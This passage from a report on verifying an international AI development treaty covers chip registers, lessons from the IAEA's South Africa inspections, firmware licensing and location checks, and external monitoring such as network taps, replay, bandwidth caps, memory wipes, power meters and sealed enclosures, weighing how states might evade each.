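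Inspectors would have the least information while chips were in transit or in a warehouse. Location checks work only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on observers or sealed containers.

The 90 days between updates also leave time for unreported moves. A state could remove 1,000 H100s the day after an update, train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and return the chips long before the next update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests security cameras and controls at the perimeter of each site if inspections are too infrequent to catch this.

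### Whether to track chips or data centers

Inspectors could start with data centers instead of chips, requiring states to declare every large one and searching for any they left out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives three arguments for tracking chips.

First, a government could hide data centers large enough to matter. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Twenty of the 5,000-chip sites could work together on a training run that needed 100,000 chips. Under Scher and colleagues' lower threshold, one site would be enough.

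Another reason is that most data centers do little AI work. Non-AI computing accounted for over 80% of data center power use in 2024, so inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips. Some of these buildings house classified government networks, which no state would want foreign inspectors to enter.

The third argument is that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it from then on.

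This last argument is much weaker for existing chips, which left the factory before anyone was tracking them. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the chips' movements from commercial records, and they would not know about any chip missing from those records. They might still find the building that housed it, using satellite images or electricity data that the owner could not easily falsify. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e.

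*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and the buildings that house them, with more reliance on chips. Searching for buildings deserves more weight for legacy chips than for new ones, because tracking legacy chips depends on old paperwork and searching for buildings does not. The draft treaty combines the two methods by listing individual chips and requiring states to keep them at declared sites.

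### Why the first declaration is the weakest

Inspectors can check every register except the first against the one before it. They start with the earlier register, add the chips that arrived, subtract those that left and compare the result with the new register. If a state leaves a chip off the first register, that chip will never appear in a later transfer, and inspectors who pick serial numbers from the register will never ask to see it.

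Even an honest state would have gaps in its first declaration, because its companies will have thrown away broken chips without certifying their destruction. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, the owners of 1 million chips would replace 4,500 a year. Some of the broken chips would go back to the manufacturer, leaving a record, but others might not. A state that had hidden 4,500 working H100s could claim to have scrapped them, and those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

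Inspectors could ask for maintenance records and warranty claims, but would probably have to accept some unexplained chip losses. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to start estimating other countries' chip stocks before the agreement takes effect, which would give inspectors something to compare the first register with. They also warn that requiring states to declare their largest clusters first and smaller ones later could give them more time to hide chips.

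### How inspectors tested South Africa's first declaration

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and in October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The country had secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and melted down their uranium before its inspection agreement took effect. The list included the uranium but did not mention the bombs. The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

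Enrichment separates uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238 without creating or destroying either. Inspectors therefore began by checking whether the uranium-235 that went into a plant equaled the amount in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers and any losses. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the figures did not balance for either enrichment plant. One possible reason was that the main plant had no formal program for measuring its depleted uranium, which its managers considered of little value.

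The inspectors also had operating records going back to the 1970s, although safeguards agreements require plants to keep such records for only five years. The plant's electricity use and operating history were consistent with its declared output. In September 1992, the IAEA reported that it had found "no evidence" that the declaration was incomplete. Its inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where officials showed them a building and said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop.

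In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons, a week after ordering the destruction of the program's documents. Vastrap, a site that IAEA inspectors had already visited, turned out to have two shafts for underground nuclear tests. The IAEA had reported finding no evidence of testing there, which was consistent with the facts, since South Africa had abandoned the site in 1977, before it completed a bomb. But the inspectors had not established that the site was built for a nuclear weapons program.

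Inspectors returned to the enrichment records and examined thousands more. Technical reports described chemical losses inside the main plant, and the discrepancy in its material balance shrank. By September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the IAEA considered it reasonable to conclude that the declared highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). It had still not resolved the discrepancy at the second plant, which made low-enriched uranium.

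This took nearly two years in a country that had given up its weapons and let inspectors visit every site they asked to see. The United States and China would keep their chips, and inspectors would have far more sites to check in each country.

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors would not face the measurement errors that complicated the South African balance. But no physical law fixes how many working chips a factory gets from its materials, because the share of defective ones varies. Uranium can also leave traces in and around a building, which is why the inspectors took environmental samples at Vastrap, but chips leave no such traces once removed. Old electricity records could still help, since the operators of a site that had used several megawatts for years would need to explain what they had been running.

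## Adding controls to deployed chips through firmware

A complete register would show inspectors where a state's chips should be, but it would not limit what the chips do. Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, but its maker can issue new firmware. An update could make a deployed chip answer location checks or stop working without a license. How well this works depends on security features that the maker built in before selling the chip.

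### What the chip must already contain

The most important feature is signed firmware. The maker uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for each version. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. With secure boot, the chip starts by running a small program in permanent memory, which checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the next, and so on. An owner can't remove a control by writing new firmware, because the chip won't run firmware that the maker hasn't signed.

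Many chips also contain an identity key, a secret number unique to each chip. In a process called attestation, the chip can use this key to sign a statement of which firmware it is running. A remote inspector could then compare the statement with the maker's list of approved versions to confirm that the owner had installed an update.

According to CNAS, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the features that such controls need. Some firms sell operating licenses that let them turn off certain chip functions remotely. But support differs between generations. Nvidia's software for managing large numbers of chips includes attestation, but daily.dev reports that this works only on the Blackwell generation and the newer Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the older Hopper generation outside China by October 2025. Hopper chips may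 still be usable for some controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that working prototypes of location checks already exist on the H100, a Hopper chip.

### Checking location by signal delay

In a location check, a chip uses its identity key to sign a server's challenge, and the delay before its reply limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

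maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Because each challenge is a new random number, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. Using several servers narrows the area further.

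Ordinary network delays limit the precision of location verification. Each 0.2 milliseconds of unexplained delay adds 30 kilometers to the possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles.

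That is enough to show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is not in Beijing. It is much less useful against a state that moves chips from a declared site to a hidden building across town. Under a treaty, the more useful signal might be a missed response, since a chip can't respond while it is being transported. Daily checks would reveal removals that a register updated every 90 days could miss.

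But broken chips also stop responding. If owners replace 0.45% of their chips each year, as one American supercomputing center did, a fleet of 1 million would lose about 12 chips a day. Network faults would temporarily disconnect others. Inspectors could treat an unresponsive chip as a reason to visit, but not as proof of cheating.

### Licensing a fixed amount of work

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a minimal form of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The licensing is offline because the chip needs no network connection; its owner can fetch a license separately and load it by hand.

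In outline, a chip's owner would send the chip's identity to the license issuer, which would return a signed license for that chip alone to do a set amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring the work in operations or memory transfers. The firmware would check the signature and subtract the chip's work from the allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down.

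Petrie estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have three fairly common features:

| Feature | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Install firmware with no licensing check |
| Rollback protection | Reinstall the maker's older firmware, from before licensing |
| Secure memory that keeps its contents without power | Reset the count and use an old license again |

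The firmware also needs a reliable way to measure how much work the chip does. Ansari notes that the H100's existing counters could do this if engineers added logic to enforce a maximum. This would be the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against a hostile owner, so Ansari recommends it for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. For future chips, Petrie has also designed a hardware version with about 10,000 small security blocks that each check licenses independently and together would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat many of these checks, while a firmware version might have only one.

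A license limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations per second. Thirty-day licenses for 10,000 H100s would permit 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 26 times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single training run. A state that withdrew soon after receiving them could use all of that computation to train a forbidden model. To prevent this, each license would have to run out after 28 hours of use, or after 17 minutes if the state had 1 million H100s. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, licenses for 1 million H100s could last 28 hours.

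Rival states would also have to agree on who issues the licenses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could misuse the system alone. Offline licensing makes this difficult because chips stop working by default unless they have a valid license. If the United States and China both had to sign every license, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign.

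### What Nvidia and Congress are doing now

Nvidia already offers location tracking through Fleet Intelligence, a program that chip owners install on their servers. It sends Nvidia data on the chips' condition and performance. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the program uses this data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia introduced the software as an optional service and said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to TechSpot, Nvidia can see that a chip is in a forbidden region but can't disable it.

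On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States but gave no start date, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia had sold nearly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The rule also leaves out the large American cloud companies, whose chips would concern Chinese negotiators most.

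The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would legally require some form of tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. As worded, the requirement appears to leave out chips in the United States and chips already abroad that nobody moves or resells. It would therefore apply to few of the legacy chips that a treaty would have to cover.

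The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Kill switches have also been disputed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version under which nothing in the Act requires a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Action Fund describes this as a ban, but Nvidia could still add offline licensing voluntarily under the clause. The Act just would not require it to.

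On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text.

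### Why a state is harder to bind than a company

A company that rents out Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia for repairs, software fixes and its next order, so it has good reason to install an update. A government with a large stock of chips and a strong motive to cheat might give up all three to avoid the update.

A state could refuse a firmware update that adds controls, because a chip with old firmware keeps working. Rollback protection prevents a return to the old firmware only after the new version is installed, so inspectors would have to watch the installation or check each chip's firmware by attestation. The state could also keep chips off the network, which would prevent them from responding to location checks. Licensing still works on a disconnected chip, but only if the owner has already installed the update.

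A state could also attack the chips physically. CNAS warns that makers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware. A government laboratory might extract an identity key or interfere with the licensing check. A firmware update can't add a tamper-proof enclosure to a chip sold without one, or repair a flaw in the chip's permanent startup program.

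The chipmaker itself could sign firmware that leaves out the control. A commercial buyer can't make Nvidia do this, but the US government might be able to, and China's government might have similar influence over Huawei.

| Chips | Who signs the firmware | Main reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | An American company | China could refuse the update, fearing sabotage or spying |
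| Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in the United States | American companies | The US government could obtain firmware without the control |
| Huawei chips in China | A Chinese company | China's government could do the same |

For chips in the last two rows, the other side would need to inspect the firmware's source code, confirm that the chips were running that code, and have a say in what firmware the maker signed next. It would also have to trust that the chips' circuits matched their published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. They warn that states may have to replace insecure chips, and think external monitoring devices could be the best way to adapt existing hardware.

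### Whether partial control is worth having

Despite these weaknesses, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for supplementing export controls with firmware controls. It says the firmware controls are meant to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, which doesn't require perfect security. Petrie likewise presents firmware licensing as a partial solution that could speed up the arrival of a more secure hardware version.

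This argument is convincing for smuggling, because every chip that a control disables reduces the buyer's computing power. It is weaker for a treaty with a low compute threshold. If a control worked on 99% of a state's 1 million H100s, the other 10,000 could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. They would need 116 days to reach 10^26, which would give inspectors a better chance of noticing.

The type of attack matters as much as the number of chips. Once someone finds a flaw in the firmware, they may be able to use it on every chip of that generation within days, whereas a physical attack has to be repeated on each chip. If modifying one chip took a technician a day, 100 technicians would need 100 days to modify 10,000, and inspectors who visited during that time might see signs of the work. Ansari argues that the standard for a treaty should be that the hardware reveals tampering, as nuclear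 safeguards do, even if it can't prevent it.

Firmware controls are therefore worth using on commercially owned chips, because companies have more to lose than states and fewer ways to attack the controls. On state-controlled chips, the controls could alert inspectors to a problem, but an agreement should not rely on them to block a forbidden training run.

### Which chip generations to update

Updating a chip generation takes engineers' time and needs the maker's cooperation, so negotiators would have to choose which generations are worth updating. They could ask four questions about each.

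| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does a state have enough of these chips to cross the threshold before inspectors would notice? | Keep them on the register without an update |
| Do the chips have an identity key and all three features that licensing needs? | Use external monitors or retire the chips |
| Will the maker write the update, and will both sides accept it? | Use external monitors or retire the chips |
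| Would defeating the control on enough chips take longer than the gap between inspections? | Use the update only as an alarm, alongside external monitors |

The answer to the first question depends on the compute threshold. A group of old chips worth 100 H100e would take 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but 32 years to reach 10^26. Negotiators would have to count chip generations together if they could jointly train a model. Otherwise, a state could split a large fleet into several small exempt ones.

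China's 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to about 224,000 H100s, could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in 75 minutes and 10^26 FLOP in about five days, so they matter under either threshold. The H20 belongs to the Hopper generation, so Nvidia would have to confirm that it has the necessary features. China would then have to let an American company change the firmware on all 1.5 million chips, and many owners would have little reason to volunteer theirs.

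## Adding monitoring equipment around deployed chips

External equipment monitors the data and electricity flowing in and out of servers, so unlike firmware controls, it doesn't depend on the chip's maker or on security features inside the chip. Inspectors could therefore install it in an existing data center, even one full of insecure legacy chips.

Baker and colleagues include such equipment in a scheme of six verification layers. The layers gather evidence in largely independent ways, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

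| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips' logs of their own activity | States may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | The analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Few staff may know, and they may be loyal |
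| Interviews | Inconsistencies in staff's answers | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The main technical options for legacy chips are the network taps and analog sensors. Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Enforcing the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require finer monitoring, because much smaller projects could reach it.

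### Recording traffic with network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. On a fiber-optic cable, a simple splitter can divert some of the light to a second receiver without interrupting the connection. The tap can compute a hash of the data instead of storing it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors keep the hashes and their timestamps, while the data center's owner keeps the original data. If inspectors later ask what the chips were doing at a certain time, the owner must produce data that matches the hash.

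The cheapest place for taps is the edge of the data center, where they can cover all traffic entering or leaving. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that a group of 256 Nvidia chips serving a chatbot produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, that is 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A site with 200,000 chips would produce about 600 Gb/s. Even if traffic were 100 times greater, the tap hardware would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

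Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would add 0.3 to 0.5% to the cost of a data center, and taps on the optical links between chips 0.2 to 1.5%. There is too much traffic between chips to record, so inspectors would have to sample it. They would also miss any traffic that stays within a rack wired with copper, which a passive splitter can't tap. Google can connect more than 9,000 TPUs in one group, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside a group without its traffic crossing a tap between groups.

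Inspectors would want to control the tap, but the owner would worry that it was sending them secrets. Cankaya suggests putting a second splitter on the tap's output, so that the owner could see every bit that leaves and recompute the hashes to check that the tap sends nothing else. Neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for this purpose.

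Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, tested in *Network Traffic Hashing* whether a tap could compute hashes fast enough. It sent traffic at up to 400 Gb/s to a server with a 32-core processor. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, two of the three types of hash function kept up. None of the three kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. A specialized Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 Gb/s.

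The two faster hash types use a secret key. The owner couldn't recompute the hashes without that key, so these types conflict with Cankaya's solution. The third type, BLAKE3, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. AI data centers use packets of that size heavily, but they also have links that run at 800 Gb/s. Amodo Design's setup would need roughly one server per link. Amodo Design plans to try programmable chips, which could be smaller and which Cankaya expects to be fast enough.

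The owner could also hide messages in the parts of a packet that carry addresses and other delivery information. A tap that rewrites those parts could remove most of the hidden data. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second would still get through, and considers this rate the most important unknown for a system that relies on edge taps alone.

### Replaying a sample of the work

Hashes prove that certain data passed through a cable, but not that the declared program produced it. To check the program, inspectors can choose a recorded output at random and have the owner load the original input, the model and the code into a separate cluster, which runs the computation again. If the result doesn't match the hash, either the chips did something other than the declared work or the replay failed for a technical reason.

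Inspectors would need to replay only a small fraction of the work. If they replayed one computation in 1,000, they would have a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsified 3,000 computations. The check works best against violations made up of many small computations, such as an undeclared model that serves thousands of users.

Exact replay is difficult because AI chips perform many operations in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. A different order changes how the chips round numbers, and a difference in a single bit produces a different hash. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a way to reproduce inference (running a trained model) exactly without slowing it down. Training would still need a similar solution if an agreement permitted some of it.

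A successful replay also doesn't show that the program is allowed. Someone must examine the code and model, and Baker and colleagues count testing for deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems.

Replay requires more trust than any other external method. Inspectors must trust the results from the cluster that repeats the computation, and the owner must trust that the cluster won't leak the model or customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the computation on several different trusted systems, so that the result doesn't depend on any single one.

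### Limiting connections between racks

Inspectors could also restrict traffic instead of analyzing it. Chips in different racks exchange huge amounts of data when they train a model together, but a rack that only runs a model mainly receives questions and sends answers. Capping the bandwidth of each rack's connection could therefore obstruct large training runs while still permitting inference.

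Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes (MB) per second and the racks are training a model with 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At one byte per parameter, sending one update takes

1 trillion bytes ÷ 10 million bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Limits on communication would almost stop ordinary training, which exchanges an update after every step, and each step takes seconds. But newer training methods need much less communication, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that they could make such limits ineffective.

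Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification systems, designed a version for racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Its paper *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* recommends a cap of 125 MB per second, which would let the same update through in a little over two hours. The company chose this cap because a busy rack processing many images might legitimately receive 30 to 60 MB per second. The design also sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, which would make it harder for racks to pass work to one another.

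Lucid Computing estimates that these restrictions would multiply the chips or time needed to train a 60-trillion-parameter model by at least 350. It assumes such a model is about ten times the size of today's frontier models. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, not an experiment. The multiplier falls in proportion as the cap rises, so a cap of 1.25 gigabytes per second would reduce it to 35.

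The design is much less effective against smaller models. By Lucid Computing's figures, one rack can do about 2.9 × 10^17 training operations per second and has 13.5 terabytes (TB) of fast memory, enough to train a model with more than 1 trillion parameters. It could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 40 days without communicating with another rack, though reaching 10^26 FLOP would take it 11 years. Limits on communication between racks can therefore help enforce only thresholds too high for a single rack to reach quickly.

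This method requires little trust. The equipment only measures and limits the amount of traffic, so inspectors don't need to see what the traffic contains, and each side could install its own device on the same cable. The devices use standard networking parts. The bigger drawback is that developers couldn't train or fine-tune models on these racks and would have to move tools such as web search to other machines. An agreement that allowed some training would need separate sites for it.

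### Wiping memory

A rack under a traffic cap could still train a model slowly, saving its progress in memory. Inspectors could interrupt this by requiring the owner to erase all of the rack's memory regularly and reload only approved models.

To prove that the memory is empty, the owner fills it with numbers that the inspectors can predict. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow very little time for an answer. If the owner has kept other data there, the correct numbers will be missing and the owner will have to recalculate them. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the time limit is 1 millisecond. Recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps, but the test processor could do only about 41,000 in that time.

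This method doesn't require inspectors to trust the owner's chips, and it reveals nothing about the erased data. But the owner has to wipe every device at the same time. Otherwise, the owner could move data from one device to another and back.

Amodo Design first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2,000 MB of memory. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could generate the numbers, and used the results to estimate that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 rack would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the tray's working time.

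Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo Design filled a 1 TB disk at an average of 160 MB per second, although the manufacturer advertised 4,000. At the measured speed, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take more than 24 hours. That figure is extrapolated from one disk, since Amodo Design did not time wiping a whole rack. Writing to several disks in parallel could shorten the time.

Some memory would also go unwiped. Amodo Design expects to reduce this to less than 1 GB by using a minimal operating system. But disks contain spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, which may add up to more than 100 TB in a full rack. An owner who reprogrammed the disks could hide data there. The simplest solution may be to keep disks out of the racks and monitor the connection to them.

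Wiping also depends on controls over traffic, because a rack could send out its training progress before a wipe and load it again afterward. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that progress takes up about 800 GB at 8 bytes per parameter. A rack could send that much in under two hours through a cap of 125 MB per second. Inspectors would need taps and replay to notice that the outgoing data was not answers to users, or random routing to stop the same rack from loading it again.

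### Measuring power

A power meter on the cable that supplies a data center is simpler than any of these devices. Inspectors can own it, seal it and read it without handling the data center owner's data. It is also useful because training draws power in a recognizable pattern. Chips use a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange updates, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference for many users produces less regular changes in power use.

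*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated data centers whose owners made no attempt to hide the training, it caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings per second.

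In simulations of eight ways to hide the rhythm, the only one that worked against the detector was to vary the work in each training step by extreme amounts. This hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this method required 93 to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model.

A false-alarm rate of 1% every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. The full-day test reduces the rate to 0.1% per run. If inspectors monitored 200 sites this way, they would get about one false alarm every five days, which they could follow up with a visit.

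Real data centers may be harder to monitor than simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues did not model an owner with enough batteries to smooth out the power supply completely, which would erase the pattern. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. In their simulations, the hidden run used at least 20% of the computing load's power, but a run on 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000 would use about 1%.

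Other sensors get more detail by measuring closer to the chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. But the probe took 10 million readings a second, and inspectors would need a probe for each monitored chip.

Power readings are much less informative about how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculated how much extra work an owner could hide without using a suspicious amount of energy:

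maximum hidden work = unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The unexplained energy is large because the energy per operation depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. The owner can do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, as long as the chips have time for both.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that an owner could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chips' capacity, and 116% in the worst case. The total can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chips process faster than the declared one. With more restrictions on the owner, including replays of the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

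If the 5.9% figure also applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, the owner could hide the work of 590 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. A power meter is therefore better for detecting large training runs than for accounting for all of a site's computing.

### Sealing the racks

Taps and caps work only if data can't leave by another route. An owner might hide a radio transmitter in a server, send signals through the power cables, or use ultrasound in the cooling pipes. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines these routes. In one experiment it cites, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall without an added transmitter. In another, ultrasound carried 17 million bits per second through 6 centimeters of steel.

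MIRI's design is meant to limit hidden traffic to a few thousand bits per second, not to block every signal. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years to copy. A group of eight racks would sit inside a sheet-metal enclosure with radio jammers and sensors. Filters would clean the power supply, and cooling water would fall through air into a tank to interrupt sound. A glass plate under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

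Inspectors would also need to know whether someone had opened their equipment. MIRI suggests setting the electronics in clear resin with reflective particles, whose random arrangement would be hard to copy. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections would protect the rest.

The enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the taps, and a similar one around the replay cluster would make it harder for inspectors to steal a model. But the second enclosure wouldn't protect short secrets, because a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would leak in 16 seconds at 5,000 bits per second.

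MIRI estimates that the monitoring parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. The design came from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that states would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

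### How close the equipment is to ready

In the most optimistic view, states could verify some agreements within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers several approaches workable. One would need simple verification hardware in each data center and a shared data center, verified by both sides, that could run checks without revealing secrets. Cankaya thinks a small demonstration could use parts already on sale and notes that the German stock exchange uses similar equipment to record trading.

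Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect states could probably get around both external layers until research makes substantial progress. For network taps, the missing parts include suitable taps, trusted clusters, and a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. For sensors, they include the sensors themselves, tamper-proof server enclosures, and a way to predict how much power an honest workload should use.

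Later work has begun to fill some of these gaps. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo Design says it is building a pilot that combines taps and replay on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team will try to defeat it and publish the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the project will last 18 months. It also cites an Amodo Design assessment that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field.

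The two views are compatible, because many of the components exist and some have worked at useful speeds in tests, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system can withstand a state that has studied it and controls the building. Amodo Design and Lucid Computing develop this equipment themselves, so the results from the government-funded team will be stronger evidence than either company's estimates.

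Cost is less of an obstacle. The highest estimates for storage taps, taps between chips and enclosures add up to about 2.5% of the cost of the monitored site, or roughly $230 million for a site as expensive as Colossus 1. This excludes the replay cluster, staff and lost working time. Producing the equipment may be harder than paying for it. Cankaya says that taps for copper links would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start, and that the optical switches needed for sampling traffic could be in short supply.

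A state that withdrew openly could remove the taps and meters. Caps on connections might delay the state longer if inspectors had removed the cables and switches needed for large training runs, because it would have to replace them.

### Which methods would work on Huawei chips

Because external monitoring doesn't depend on a chip's maker, American inspectors could use it on Huawei chips and Chinese inspectors could use it on Google's TPUs. Some methods would still need adapting to each type of chip.

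| Method | What Huawei chips would require |
|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the site | Little change, because they record ordinary network traffic |
| Taps between chips | Optical links that inspectors can split, or Huawei's help with copper ones |
| Replay | A cluster of Huawei chips, or software that exactly reproduces their arithmetic |
| Caps on connections | New limits based on the memory and speed of Huawei's racks |
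| Memory wiping | New software to fill the chips' memory, and new time limits |
| Power meters | Measurements of how Huawei chips use power in training and inference |
| Enclosures | A different size, and filters that suit the power supply |

Replay would be the hardest to adapt. If the cluster used Huawei chips, American inspectors would have to trust those chips to produce accurate results. If it used other chips, small differences in rounding could make honestly reported work look false. Taps on copper links would raise a similar problem of trust, because Huawei would have to modify its own switches to copy the traffic.

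None of the tests described above used Huawei chips. A pilot on Huawei hardware would need chips and technical details that China might be reluctant to share before an agreement. Edge taps, power meters and enclosures would be the easiest methods to start with, because inspectors could install them without knowing much about the chips.

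## Storing, disabling or destroying chips that cannot be monitored

Some chips will be unsuitable for both firmware controls and external monitoring. They may lack an identity key, or their owner may refuse to allow foreign equipment in the building. The owner could still switch the chips off, put them in sealed storage, exchange them for covered chips, or destroy them.

| Choice | Main cost | How soon the owner could use the chips again | What the other side can confirm |
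|---|---|---|---|
| Verified power-off | Lost use and constant checks | Within hours | The chips are off now |
| Sealed storage | Lost use, transport and guarding | Weeks or months | Nobody has opened the containers |
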